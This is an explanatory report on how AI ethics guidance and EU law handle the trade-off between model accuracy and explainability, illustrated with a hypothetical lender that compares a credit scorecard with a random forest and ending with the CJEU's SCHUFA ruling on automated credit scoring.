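# Explainability and accuracy in AI ethics and governance guidance

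## What explanation duties require and why accuracy may suffer

Organisations use AI systems to help decide who gets a loan, a job interview, a hospital scan or a welfare payment. Governments, regulators and international bodies have responded with guidance and law, much of which asks organisations to tell people when a system is in use, explain its output and answer for the result. The output can be hard to explain because some of the most accurate models are too complex for anyone to follow. An organisation may therefore have to choose between more accurate predictions and decisions that somebody can account for. Researchers disagree about how often that choice arises.

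Transparency means telling people that an AI system is in use, for what purpose and with what data. Explainability is the ability to give a person understandable reasons for a system's output. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of 38 mostly wealthy countries, makes the same distinction in *Transparency and explainability (Principle 1.3)*, a commentary on one of its AI principles. A bank that prints "we use an automated credit model" on its application form has been transparent, but it has not yet explained to a rejected applicant why it turned them down.

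Accountability concerns who answers for the system. The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) holds the people and organisations that build and run AI systems answerable for their proper functioning. It also asks them to keep datasets, processes and decisions traceable, so that someone can later analyse an output or respond to an inquiry. A bank can do all this for a model it cannot explain. It can store the inputs, model version and score for every applicant without knowing why a particular score was high.

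Guidance documents disagree about what "interpretability" and "explainability" mean. In NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of the US standards institute's risk framework, explainability concerns how a system reached a decision and interpretability concerns why. *Transparent AI* (Ramachandram, Joshi and colleagues, 2025), a white paper from the Vector Institute in Toronto, almost reverses these definitions, using interpretability for how the model works inside and explainability for why it produced a particular decision. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Bank for International Settlements, finds no agreed definition of explainability. One US banking regulator asks whether bank staff can reasonably understand the system, while the OECD asks whether the people it affects can. Anyone reading a rule that requires a system to be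 "explainable" therefore has to check who must be able to understand it.

The term "interpretable" is least problematic when it describes a model. An interpretable model is one whose own workings a person can follow, such as a points scorecard or a short list of rules. An opaque model, or black box, is too complex for a person to follow from input to output.

The developer builds the system, and the deployer uses it in its own work or decisions. The EU AI Act, the European Union's 2024 law on AI, calls the developer the "provider". A lender that writes its own scorecard is both developer and deployer. A lender that rents one from a scoring company is only a deployer and may know little about how it works. This can be a problem because, according to Cutter's *Explain Yourself*, the Act places most of its obligations on the provider but the duty to explain a decision on the deployer. Affected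 people are those whose loan, job or treatment is at stake, and they may never deal with the developer.

### Who the explanation is for

Someone who receives an adverse decision, one that refuses, ends or worsens something for them, mostly needs to know what counted against them and whether it was right. The OECD suggests giving the main factors, or saying why a similar-looking case ended differently, in a form that lets the person challenge the outcome. Plain wording is not enough if the factor itself means nothing to the reader. *Improving Explanations* (Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of a bank that refuses a loan because the applicant's "income" was below 40,000 and her "character" was too low. She can check the income, but it is unclear what she could do about the character.

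The operator, such as a loan officer or a radiologist, must instead decide whether to follow the system in the case at hand. Ramachandram and colleagues describe a loan officer who receives a recommendation with its key risk factors, compares them with the criteria she already uses, and then accepts, changes or overrides it. A radiologist reading a stroke patient's scan may be better off with a quick, partial explanation than a complete one that arrives late. Operators also need to know when the system tends to go wrong. Under Recital 72 of the EU AI Act, developers should design high-risk systems so that deployers can understand how they work.

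However, an operator's approval is weak evidence that an explanation is true. Ramachandram and colleagues cite 2023 research in which domain experts trusted explanations that agreed with their existing beliefs, while laypeople based their trust on faithfulness, or how closely an explanation matches what the model actually did.

Auditors look at the model more than at any one decision. They want its assumptions, logic and known limits documented, and they want to be able to reproduce its results. A regulator has to look across thousands of decisions for problems that no single letter would reveal, such as unlawful discrimination or, in insurance, risks that a company has systematically underpriced. A 200-page validation file can help with this work, but it would not help the woman with the low "character" score. International guidance for insurance supervisors, which Pérez-Cruz and colleagues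 summarise, therefore recommends that auditors and supervisors get fuller technical information than policyholders do.

### A lender with two models

A hypothetical lender has 10,000 loan applicants, of whom 1,000 would default and 9,000 would repay. It can rank the applicants by risk with either of two models, and it will approve the 7,000 who look safest.

The first is a scorecard. A simplified version might give 30 points for a missed payment in the past year, 20 for debts above 40% of income and 10 for less than a year in the current job, with refusal at 40 points or more. An applicant with a missed payment and debts above 40% of income would have 50 points and be refused. She can see the two principal reasons for her refusal, meaning the specific main factors behind it, and can say so if the missed payment is a clerical error. She can also work out that without the missed payment she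 would have had 20 points and got the loan. This is a counterfactual explanation, a statement of what would have had to differ in the input for the outcome to change. Neither explanation requires a special technique, because both follow directly from the scorecard's rules.

The lender's other model is an ensemble of decision trees. A decision tree is a branching series of questions that ends in a prediction, and a single tree can be very easy to read. Breiman, the statistician who developed the random forest, the best-known ensemble of this kind, recalls showing a large tree to a room of Colorado judges in a study of court delays (Breiman, 2001). One branch identified a slow district, and on his way out he heard one judge tell another that he had known all along that the district was slow.

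A random forest grows perhaps 100 such trees on the same data, randomly limiting which variables each branch may use. Each tree classifies the applicant separately, and the forest uses the majority result. Suppose 58 trees point to refusal and 42 to approval. The missed payment appears in most of the trees, but at different depths and after different earlier questions, so it affects the result strongly on some paths and barely on others. The lender could disclose every tree and still not give the applicant a reason she could use. Breiman graded single trees A+ for interpretability and B for prediction, and forests F for interpretability and A+ for prediction.

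Crook, Schlüter and Speith (2023), in *Revisiting the Performance-Explainability Trade-Off in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, name three things that can make a model hard to read: its size, the kind of representation it uses, and the way its features interact. The scorecard is short, uses everyday quantities, and subtracts 30 points for a missed payment whatever else is true of the applicant. The forest is hard to read because of its size and the way its features interact, though each of its splits still uses a familiar quantity, such as debt or income. A deep neural network usually has all three problems, since it builds internal features of its own that may not match any concept people have a word for.

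How much better is the ensemble? Accuracy means how often or how well a model's predictions match what happens, measured on cases it was not trained on. The obvious measure, the share of correct predictions, misleads here: a lender that approved everybody would be right 90% of the time. Credit modellers therefore tend to use the AUC (short for "area under the curve"), which is the chance that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. In this example a default is the positive case, so:

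AUC = P(risk score of a random defaulter > risk score of a random good payer), with a tie counting as half.

AUC is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for perfect ranking. The lender's applicants form 9 million pairs of one defaulter and one good payer. The scorecard, with an AUC of 0.72, ranks about 6.48 million of these pairs correctly, and the ensemble, with an AUC of 0.74, ranks 6.66 million correctly.

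| | Scorecard | Opaque model |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Defaulters approved | 420 | 392 |
| Defaulters refused | 580 | 608 |
| Good payers approved | 6,580 | 6,608 |
| Good payers refused | 2,420 | 2,392 |

Switching to the opaque model means 28 fewer bad loans for the lender and 28 more loans to people who will repay. For a lender with a million applicants, this gain would be a hundred times larger. But under either model, about four in five of the 3,000 applicants refused would have repaid. Those who would have repaid have the strongest interest in an explanation, and the opaque model reduces their number by about 1%.

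### Three costs under one name

Organisations that object to the burden of explainability may have different problems in mind. The OECD mentions its effects on accuracy, privacy, security and financial cost together. It helps to consider three of these effects separately, because a lender would need different evidence for each.

One way to lose accuracy is to restrict the type of model. If the lender rules out the ensemble because nobody can read it, it gives up the 0.02 of AUC and the 28 better decisions on each side. The OECD explains that a model people can understand may have to use a small set of variables, which may not be the best set for a complex problem. NIST likewise warns of a trade-off between predictive accuracy and interpretability, but only as something organisations might face. A lender that claims this loss should be able to show both models' results on the same held-out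 applicants.

Disclosure can also compromise secrecy or security. *Transparency towards Stakeholders*, a text on AI and data protection law, gives the example of a university that uses an algorithm to detect cheating in exams: a student who knows how it works may find a way round it. Public authorities make the same argument about fraud detection, and companies worry about revealing commercially sensitive information. These concerns have little to do with whether the model is opaque. If anything, the scorecard is easier to game than an opaque model, since an applicant who has seen the points table knows which debt to move into a relative's name. Publishing the table would not immediately change the scorecard's AUC, though the AUC could fall later as applicants adapted. The risk of gaming is also a much better reason to withhold the table than to withhold the two reasons for one applicant's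 result. The OECD similarly says that transparency does not in general extend to source code or proprietary datasets.

The explanation can also be wrong. The lender can keep its ensemble and use a separate method, such as SHAP or LIME, to produce a post-hoc explanation, an account of the opaque model's output made after the fact. SHAP and LIME estimate how much each input contributed to a prediction. Such methods don't change the model's accuracy, as Rossberg and colleagues note, but some of them rely on a simplified stand-in for the model and may be less faithful to it. So the lender keeps its AUC of 0.74 but may tell a refused applicant that the reason was her short time in the job, when it was her debts. She could then stay in the job for a year, reapply and be refused again. Measuring the model's AUC would not reveal this mistake, so someone has to test the explanation against the model.

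Terminology makes this last drawback easy to miss. *Can AI Explain Itself?* summarises a NIST draft on explainable AI that lists "accuracy" among its principles. The draft uses the word for faithfulness, meaning that the explanation correctly reflects the system's process. An accurate model can have a false explanation, and vice versa.

### How the trade-off became received wisdom

People were trading simple models against complex ones long before AI guidance existed, but Breiman gave the best-known statement of the problem when he wrote that simplicity and accuracy were in conflict. His paper described two cultures in statistics. Most of his colleagues assumed that a fairly simple equation had generated their data, and they seldom checked how well it predicted. Breiman sided with a smaller group, many of them computer scientists, who treated the process that generated the data as unknowable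 and judged a model by its predictions on new cases.

Breiman's evidence was a comparison of single trees with random forests on ten datasets. The forest cut the error rate from 17.1% to 6.2% on handwritten ZIP code digits and from 5.9% to 2.9% on breast cancer cases. On diabetes data it cut the rate only from 25.3% to 24.2%, so choosing the single tree would sacrifice little accuracy. The size of the gap evidently depends on the data. The comparison also included only one readable method, a tree-growing procedure from 1984, so it could not show that every readable model would be less accurate. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, objects on this ground and argues that well-optimised simple models match opaque ones on most noisy tabular data. Breiman advised pursuing accuracy first and trying to understand the model afterwards.

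DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, based a funding programme on the conflict between accuracy and explainability. According to its call for proposals, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), early AI systems reasoned with symbols that people could more or less read, and could print a trace of their steps, but they were expensive to build and broke down in messy real conditions. Machine learning worked better but was harder to explain. The call describes "an inherent tension" between predictive accuracy and explainability, with deep learning at the accurate end and decision trees at the explainable end. DARPA thought this tension could be reduced. It wanted teams to make accurate models more explainable and explainable ones more accurate, for users such as an intelligence analyst who has to know why an algorithm flagged some activity.

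The programme began in May 2017, and its picture of the problem spread widely. In *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (2019), Gunning and Aha include a chart that places families of models by learning performance and explainability. They call the chart "notional", meaning that it illustrates an idea and is not based on measurements. They also write only that there "seems to be" a tension between the two, which is slightly more cautious than the wording of the 2016 call. Similar charts still appear, including one in a 2025 paper by Ramachandram and colleagues, who tell regulators a few pages later that interpretability and accuracy are not necessarily in conflict.

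Crook and colleagues state the claim precisely enough to debate: for some real-world tasks, improving a model's performance necessarily makes it less explainable, and vice versa. The claim is limited to some tasks, but "necessarily" makes it a strong one. Breiman's forests outperformed his trees, which falls well short of showing that no readable model could have matched the forests. The claim could also be true of image recognition and false of a particular lender's loan book, so the lender would have to check using its own data.

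## What voluntary guidance says to do when a model cannot be explained

If the lender has run that check and the ensemble beats every scorecard it can build, someone must decide whether 28 fewer bad loans justify a model that gives refused applicants no usable reason. Governments and international bodies have published voluntary guidance that bears on this decision. Much of it is vague on this point, but the texts differ enough that two lenders following different ones could end up with different models.

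### Five ways to settle the conflict

The strictest rule allows a model to be used only if its decisions can be explained. The lender may not use the ensemble unless it can tell each refused applicant why it refused her, no matter how many bad loans the ensemble would prevent. How strict this rule is in practice depends on what counts as an explanation, because every model would meet it if a paragraph about "a range of financial factors" were enough.

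A milder rule makes the interpretable model the default and requires whoever wants an opaque model to show that it performs better. Under this rule, the lender has to demonstrate that the ensemble has a higher AUC before switching from the scorecard. A framework may or may not specify how large the gain must be.

Guidance can also call for more explanation when the stakes are higher. The lender could use the ensemble with hardly any explanation to decide which customers receive a leaflet about credit cards, but it would owe a refused mortgage applicant detailed reasons. This approach is sensible, but it doesn't help when the stakes are high and the lender has no good explanation to give, because it only establishes that the lender ought to have one.

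Substitute assurance is evidence, such as testing, audit trails and repeatability checks, that an organisation offers when it cannot explain a model. A framework that accepts this evidence lets a lender keep using an ensemble model and show that the system works properly, without showing why a particular applicant was refused.

A framework can instead let the organisation weigh accuracy against explainability and document its choice. Two lenders with identical models could then choose differently and both comply. Outsiders would at least have a record of who made the decision and what figures they used.

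Most texts mix these approaches, which makes them hard to classify. The best way to classify a text is by what it recommends when the stakes are high, the opaque model is more accurate and nobody has a good explanation of its output.

### Two duties of different strength in the ASEAN Guide

The Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) published its *Guide on AI Governance and Ethics* in 2024. Its ten member countries at the time wrote it for organisations that build or use "traditional" AI, which mostly predicts, filters or recommends, rather than generative AI, which produces content such as text and images. The guide is voluntary and does not replace national laws.

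The Guide puts transparency and explainability under one heading, but they are separate duties. Deployers "have a responsibility to clearly disclose" that they use an AI system. Developers and deployers share responsibility for explainability, but they need only "strive to foster general understanding" of how such systems work, which a bank could do by publishing a web page about credit scoring.

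Other passages go further and ask developers and deployers to give users more specific and detailed information when a system's decisions will affect them, including how the system reaches a decision and what it will mean for them. A loan applicant counts as a user under the ASEAN Guide's definitions. The Guide's definition of explainability also includes individuals being able to learn which factors contributed to a recommendation, which is close to what a refused applicant needs. But ASEAN never explicitly states a duty to give a person the reasons for her own refusal.

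The examples in ASEAN's guidance are better than its rules. For a system that predicts cardiac arrest, ASEAN suggests telling medical staff which factors, such as age and blood pressure, mattered most. For a credit decision, it suggests a counterfactual explanation: "you would have been approved if your average debt was 15% lower". An applicant would learn more from that sentence than from most general descriptions of an algorithm.

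### Choosing among four qualities, without accuracy

ASEAN asks developers building a model to consider whether it is explainable, repeatable, reproducible and robust. A system is repeatable if it gives the same result for the same case under the same conditions. It is reproducible if an independent team can get the same or very similar results from the documentation, and robust if it can handle errors and unexpected input. ASEAN accepts that a complex system may not have all four qualities, and tells developers to take a "risk-based approach" to deciding which matter most. It says they should ask which features of the model affect users most, and which measures are likely to build more trust.

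The list does not include accuracy, so a lender could work through this part of the Guide conscientiously and never compare the ensemble's predictions with the scorecard's. Elsewhere, ASEAN describes deep learning as making highly accurate predictions possible, and tells deployers to confirm before launch that a system achieves the desired precision. It also warns that staff who work with a very accurate system can get used to clicking "approve" and miss its occasional errors. But the Guide never weighs accuracy against explainability. Its advice on opaque models begins with "Where 'black box' models are deployed", which assumes that the lender has already decided whether to deploy one.

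The question about trust is also flawed, since people may trust an explanation merely because it fits their beliefs. A lender that chose safeguards by how much trust they create might therefore choose persuasive material over effective protection.

ASEAN relies more on risk in the chapter on human oversight, where it tells deployers to rate a system by how likely it is to cause harm and how severe the harm would be. A system that rates low on both can run with minimal human intervention, while one that rates high on both should only make recommendations, with a person making the decision. ASEAN adds that this person needs to understand the factors behind the recommendation well enough to judge whether it is accurate, fair or safe.

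If lending is high-risk, the loan officer has to know which factors moved the ensemble's score. A model whose factors nobody can identify would fail that requirement, whatever other assurance the lender had collected. ASEAN does not state this consequence, but it means the oversight chapter comes close to making an explanation, at least to the operator, a condition of using high-risk systems. The passages on black boxes contain no such limit, so a deployer who read only those would think the rule was much more permissive.

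The Guide's main illustration of explainability doesn't address the conflict between explainability and accuracy. UCARE.AI, a Singapore company, supplied four hospitals with a system that predicts a patient's bill before admission, with a stated accuracy of 82%. On request, the system also lists the features that contributed most to a prediction. ASEAN doesn't define how close an estimate must be to count as accurate. It also doesn't report whether a simpler model would have done as well, or whether anyone had checked that the listed features reflect how the model made its predictions. The case shows only that a company can offer predictions and explanations together.

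### What the substitutes can prove

When a model is difficult or impossible to explain, ASEAN's guidance offers deployers several alternatives. They may rely on "outcome-based explanations", which focus on the impact of the decision or the system's results. They may also document repeatability, traceability and auditability, or publish model cards. These alternatives differ considerably in what they can prove, as the lender's ensemble can illustrate.

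To check repeatability, the lender resubmits the same application and confirms that the ensemble returns the same score. This would catch a system that behaved erratically in live use, but not one that made a consistent mistake. If the ensemble relies on a record of a missed payment that never happened, it will refuse the applicant every time and still pass the check.

ASEAN also puts counterfactual fairness testing under this heading. The tester checks whether the decision would stay the same if the applicant differed in some protected characteristic, such as her sex. A good result can show a refused applicant that her sex was not the reason, but not what the reason was. A counterfactual explanation, despite the similar name, identifies a change that would reverse the refusal.

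Traceability means keeping an audit trail of how the system was built and how it reached its decisions, including a recorder that captures all the input data. If the lender has stored the exact data behind the applicant's score, an employee who looks at her file can find the payment wrongly recorded as missed and see where the error came from. But this only helps if somebody checks the file, and the applicant may not know that it contains an error.

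For auditability, the organisation also records where the data came from and how it processed, stored and secured the data. ASEAN notes that a system can be auditable without its owner publishing confidential information. An auditor could use these records to discover that one source of credit data was full of errors. A model card is a short document that sets out what a model is for and how its developers evaluated its performance. The lender could use its card to report the AUC of 0.74 and warn against using the model for business loans, neither of which would mention any particular applicant.

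These substitutes are mostly useful to auditors, regulators and the deployer's own staff, who need to know whether the system works and whether someone can investigate it. Interpretable models need these checks too, since a scorecard can also run on bad data. But the substitutes are less useful to an applicant who wants to know why the bank refused her, because she is asking about one decision. ASEAN acknowledges this more openly in an annex than in its main text. The annex includes a checklist, adapted from Singapore's self-assessment guide, that describes repeatability tests and counterfactual fairness testing as "lesser alternatives" for cases where explainability "cannot be practically achieved".

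### What an outcome-based explanation tells a refused applicant

The outcome-based explanation is the only substitute that ASEAN calls an explanation, but ASEAN gives no sample of one. Suppose the ensemble voted 58 trees to 42 to refuse the applicant with the missed payment and high debts. Following ASEAN's description, the bank might write that its system placed her among the riskiest 30% of applicants and that the bank lends only to the rest. It might add that the refusal will not affect her current account and that she can apply again in six months.

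Every sentence in this letter could be true, and some of it would help her plan, but it doesn't explain why she was among the riskiest 30%. She cannot dispute the missed payment because the letter doesn't mention it. She also doesn't know whether to spend the next six months paying off debt or staying in her job.

On a more generous reading, "results flowing from the AI system" might include patterns across many decisions, in which case the lender could tell her that most refused applicants had missed a payment. This would give her a hint, though perhaps a misleading one, because her own application might have failed for a different reason.

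ASEAN itself recommends counterfactuals for cases in which even experts struggle to understand a system. The lender can reduce the debts on the application by 15%, run it through the ensemble again and count the votes. If 49 trees now vote for refusal and 51 for approval, the lender can truthfully tell the applicant that she would have got the loan with debts 15% lower. It doesn't need to follow all 100 trees to find this out. The checklist includes other techniques for models that are hard to interpret, such as surrogate models (simpler models that imitate the opaque one) and sensitivity analysis, which measures how the output responds to changes in the input. Some of these explanations are unreliable, but a deployer should try them before declaring a model unexplainable and sending an outcome-based letter.

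The applicant has two other forms of protection under the Guide. ASEAN recommends a channel through which people can correct inaccurate personal data, and another through which they can request a review of a decision that materially affected them. It considers human review "reasonable" where a fully autonomous decision may have a significant impact. Together, these channels could help the woman with the false missed payment if she can see her data or the reviewer checks them unprompted. They do less for someone whose data are correct, because she can ask for a review but cannot say what she thinks the system got wrong.

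### Exceptions for fraud and intellectual property

ASEAN also allows organisations to withhold information about models they can explain. The workings of a fraud-detection system should stay confidential so that criminals cannot get round it. It also lets companies protect intellectual property, such as the trading algorithm of a robo-advisor, a service that invests customers' money automatically.

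Both exceptions are reasonable, but their limits are unclear. The ASEAN Guide refers to information on how a system functions, which a bank can usually keep secret while still telling a customer which transaction led it to block her account. The Guide does not require this narrower disclosure, nor does it suggest showing the confidential details to a regulator or an independent auditor instead. A lender could therefore claim that its scorecard is proprietary and give no reasons.

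### What the 2025 supplement changes

In 2025 ASEAN published an expanded guide on generative AI for policymakers to use alongside its 2024 guide. The new guide's passage on explainability differs from the earlier one in two relevant ways.

Unlike the 2024 Guide, ASEAN's guidance on generative AI includes a preference for models that are easier to explain. Ideally, an organisation would build or choose such a model, though ASEAN concedes that this may not always be possible. The wording is soft, with no burden of proof and no indication of how much performance an organisation should give up. Still, the preference applies when an organisation is choosing a model.

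The supplement also describes alternatives to explanation more positively, calling them "effective substitutes" where the 2024 checklist called them "lesser alternatives". They include well-documented repeatability and traceability, which ASEAN claims can let users understand the factors behind an output. This is wrong for repeatability, because an applicant can learn that the system would refuse her every time without learning anything about the factors behind the refusal.

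The claim is weaker still for generative AI. A chatbot may give different answers to the same question, and ASEAN notes, under robustness, that such systems are not deterministic and that their behaviour will fall within a range. It advises developers and deployers to set measurable benchmarks for acceptable results. This is good advice, but the evidence then shows only that answers usually stay within bounds, which is less than a repeatability test of the lender's ensemble would show. ASEAN concedes that traceability may also have limits. It says that post-hoc explanation methods are growing more sophisticated but that generative models remain difficult to explain usefully, and it calls for more research. An organisation that has to decide now may be unable to follow the supplement's preference, and the substitutes work less well for generative models.

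### How other guidance treats the hard case

The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), written by an independent group of experts, acknowledges that it is not always possible to explain why a model produced a particular output. In such cases it accepts other measures, including traceability, auditability and open communication about what the system can do, provided that the system as a whole respects fundamental rights. ASEAN's drafters consulted these guidelines and listed similar measures, but their advice on black boxes omits the proviso about fundamental rights.

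The EU group also wrote that making a system easier to explain may reduce its accuracy, and that making it more accurate may make it harder to explain. It wanted organisations to justify and document any such trade-off, and said that a system should not go ahead in that form if no ethically acceptable trade-off exists. Where a system significantly affects people's lives, it should be possible to demand a suitable explanation of how it makes decisions. In a checklist at the end of its guidance, the group asks whether developers tried to use the simplest and most interpretable model possible.

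All five approaches appear in that document, which makes it the fullest of the voluntary texts but also rather easy to quote selectively. A lender that wants to use the ensemble can cite the paragraph on substitutes, and an applicant can respond with the one on demanding an explanation. The experts did not rank the two. Substitutes are probably meant for cases where an explanation is impossible, which would exclude a lender with a nearly equivalent scorecard.

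By the time the OECD revised its principles in 2024, 47 jurisdictions, including the European Union, had endorsed them, according to the OECD's *Evolving with innovation*. The revision split the guidance on explanations in two. The 2019 version called for people to be able to challenge an outcome using plain information about the factors and logic behind it. Under the current text, organisations should give plain information on the data, factors, processes or logic behind an output "where feasible and useful". They should also give people whom the system adversely affects the information they need to challenge its output, and the OECD did not attach the same qualification to this.

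This division of duties can be read leniently or strictly. An organisation with an opaque model may decide that information on factors is not feasible and omit it. But it still owes the refused applicant enough information to challenge the decision, and it is hard to see how she could challenge a credit score without knowing at least one thing that lowered it. On that reading, the second duty restores much of the disclosure that the feasibility qualification removes. However, the whole principle asks only for information that suits the context and the state of the art, so a lender determined to disclose less could rely on that wording instead. The principle does not mention accuracy, but the OECD's commentary notes that requiring explainability may reduce it, and concludes that organisations can explain in different ways depending on such things as the significance of the outcomes. The OECD's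 2026 copy of the Recommendation lists no revision after May 2024.

UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, adopted its Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in 2021. The Recommendation also matches the level of explainability to the context and impact, and accepts that organisations may have to balance it against privacy, safety and security. It does not name accuracy there as a competing value. Where the effects are more serious, UNESCO is firmer than the OECD. If a system affects someone in a way that is not temporary, easily reversible or otherwise low-risk, a meaningful explanation should accompany the decision, and this passage makes no exception for models that are hard to explain. A refused mortgage would presumably qualify, so the lender would have to find a way to explain the ensemble or go back to the scorecard.

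Much of ASEAN's practical advice comes from the second edition of Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework, published in 2020. The framework tells organisations that cannot practicably explain a model to consider documenting that its results are repeatable. It also states that repeatability is not the same as explainability and only gives people some added confidence in the system. The advice seems to have become more optimistic each time it was reused. ASEAN adopted it but left this warning out of its main text, and by 2025 the substitutes for explanation were being described as "effective".

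Singapore has since published separate frameworks for generative AI, in 2024, and for AI agents, in January 2026. The 2024 framework has the same nine headings as ASEAN's supplement, including testing, incident reporting and security. The agent framework focuses on limiting what an agent can do and keeping people accountable for it. The emphasis has moved from explaining an output to controlling and testing the system that produces it. This makes sense for chatbots and agents, but the 2020 text is still the relevant one for the lender's credit model, which has not changed.

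Where accuracy and interpretability conflict, NIST's 2023 AI Risk Management Framework leaves the choice to the organisation. It says the right choice depends on the values at stake in that setting, and that the organisation should decide openly and be able to justify the result. It also suggests reducing the risk from an unexplained system by describing how the system works in terms suited to the user's role and knowledge. The lender could comply with either model, as long as it recorded its reasons. In July 2025 the White House told NIST to revise the framework, but the changes it ordered concerned misinformation, diversity policies and climate change, not explainability.

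NIST's *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021) describes what a good explanation would be like: the system gives evidence or reasons for its output, the recipient can understand them, they correctly reflect what the system did, and the system operates only within the conditions it was designed for and when it is sufficiently confident. The third principle, which NIST calls "explanation accuracy", is faithfulness. An organisation can use the principles to judge an explanation it already has, but they do not address whether to deploy a model that lacks one.

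The most practical advice on choosing a model comes from *Explaining decisions made with AI*, published in 2020 by Britain's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, and the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI. It advises organisations to use interpretable techniques where possible, especially where a decision could seriously affect people. An organisation should use a black box only after it has considered the risks, confirmed it has the skills and resources to manage them, and found additional tools that can explain the model well enough for its setting. The lender could therefore use its ensemble, but it would first have to justify not using the scorecard.

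The British guidance also helps show what is wrong with an outcome-based explanation. It distinguishes six kinds of explanation, including the rationale for a decision, who is responsible for it, and what impact it may have. In most cases, the ICO and the Turing Institute want organisations to prioritise rationale and responsibility and to explain impact as well, but ASEAN lets a deployer give the impact and leave out the rationale. The ICO put its guidance under review after Parliament amended data protection law in June 2025.

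The table classifies each text by its treatment of the hard case.

| Text | Who owes the duty | What must be explained | Is accuracy mentioned? | Way taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASEAN Guide, 2024 | Deployers disclose use; developers and deployers explain | How the system reaches decisions; for black boxes, impact or results | Yes, but never weighed against explainability | Substitute assurance |
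| ASEAN supplement, 2025 | Developers and deployers | Factors behind an output, or an "effective substitute" | Not in the passage on explainability | Substitute assurance, with a weak preference for explainable models |
| EU expert group, 2019 | Developers and deployers | The decision-making process, where the impact on people is significant | Yes, as a direct trade-off | All five; substitutes only if fundamental rights are respected |
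| OECD principles, 2019, revised 2024 | Everyone with an active role in the system's life | Factors or logic "where feasible and useful"; enough to challenge an output | Only in the commentary | Scaled to the stakes |
| UNESCO, 2021 | Organisations and public bodies active in the system's life | The decision, if its effects are lasting or serious | Not among the competing values named | Scaled to the stakes; a condition of use at the upper end |
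| Singapore, 2020 | Organisations deploying AI | How the model works and reaches a prediction | Not in the advice on repeatability | Substitute assurance, expressly inferior |
| NIST risk framework, 2023 | Organisations building or using AI | How the system works, in terms that suit the user | Yes, as a possible trade-off | Weigh and document |
| NIST four principles, 2021 | Nobody in particular | Outputs or processes, correctly and understandably | Yes, and separated from the accuracy of the explanation | None |
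| ICO and Turing Institute, 2020 | Organisations using AI to decide about people | Above all, the rationale and who is responsible | Yes | Interpretable model preferred |

In the hard case, the lender could deploy the ensemble with little difficulty under ASEAN's Guide, Singapore's framework or NIST's. Under UNESCO's wording, it could not do so unless it found a meaningful explanation, and under the British guidance it would be expected to explain why the scorecard was inadequate. None of these texts specifies how much extra accuracy justifies a weaker explanation. An organisation that cites "international best practice" for its decision should therefore name the text and passage it relied on.

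The Future of Privacy Forum's *Comparison of voluntary AI ethics/governance frameworks in Southeast Asia* lists transparency among the principles in both Malaysia's guidelines and Indonesia's circular on AI ethics, but records no rule for a conflict between explanation and accuracy. Malaysia's guidelines make recommendations to users, policymakers and developers, and refer explicitly to the OECD, UNESCO and ASEAN texts. Indonesia's circular addresses public and private operators in a more directive tone and concentrates on the national context.

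Malaysia's guidelines, like Singapore's framework and ASEAN's Guide, are not directly enforceable. Indonesia's circular is also technically non-binding, but it refers to obligations under binding laws, so an Indonesian lender that ignores its advice on AI could still break one of those laws. The Future of Privacy Forum considers enforcement through those laws possible, if unlikely for now.

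## Checking which duties bind you in the European Union

Three EU laws give people a right to an explanation, and a lender cannot choose which one to follow. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, applies when a computer alone makes a significant decision about someone. The Consumer Credit Directive applies to consumer loans when the lender automates any part of the credit check. The AI Act applies when the system's purpose is on a list of high-risk uses. A single refusal can meet all three tests, so the lender should check each law.

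### Is the decision solely automated?

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The recitals, introductory paragraphs that help courts interpret the law, give the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. Article 22 would therefore apply to the hypothetical lender if its software refused the 3,000 riskiest applicants without anyone looking at their files. It probably wouldn't apply if the software chose who receives a leaflet about credit cards, because that choice has so little effect on people.

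A decision can be solely automated even if the model is interpretable. For example, a lender that automatically refuses everyone who scores 40 points or more on its scorecard is making solely automated decisions.

Article 22 allows such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises them, or the person has explicitly consented. A lender relying on the contract or on consent must at least let the applicant ask for human intervention, give her point of view and contest the decision. If the lender relies on a law, that law must contain suitable safeguards.

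The test is harder to apply when one company calculates a score and another acts on it. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave a lender negative information about a woman, and the lender then refused her a loan. She asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her and asked it to erase entries she thought were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined how it calculates scores but refused, citing trade secrecy, to reveal the factors or their weights. It added that its clients made the actual decisions. The data protection authority in the state of Hesse rejected her complaint, and she appealed to a court in Wiesbaden, which referred the case to the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court.

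In its SCHUFA judgment (case C-634/21), the CJEU (2023) ruled that calculating a credit score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The Wiesbaden court had found that banks refuse a loan in almost all cases when the score is too low. The CJEU was worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to give the applicant an explanation, and the bank would have to give one but generally could not, because it did not have the information.

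The ruling was the CJEU's first interpretation of Article 22, according to Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023). The judges also read the article as a prohibition in principle, so a solely automated decision can be unlawful even if nobody has objected to it. SCHUFA therefore needed one of the three exceptions. The only candidate under national law was a German statute on credit scoring, but the Wiesbaden court doubted that it was enough, because the statute regulates how companies use scores and not how they create them. The CJEU left that question to the Wiesbaden court.

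The SCHUFA ruling concerned a score that one company supplied to another, so it does not directly settle what happens when a lender's own loan officer signs off on the ensemble's results, but its reasoning should make the lender cautious. If the officer refuses nearly everyone the ensemble scores badly, the lender will struggle to argue that she makes the decisions. It would have a better case if it had records of her regularly overturning the ensemble's results and giving reasons.

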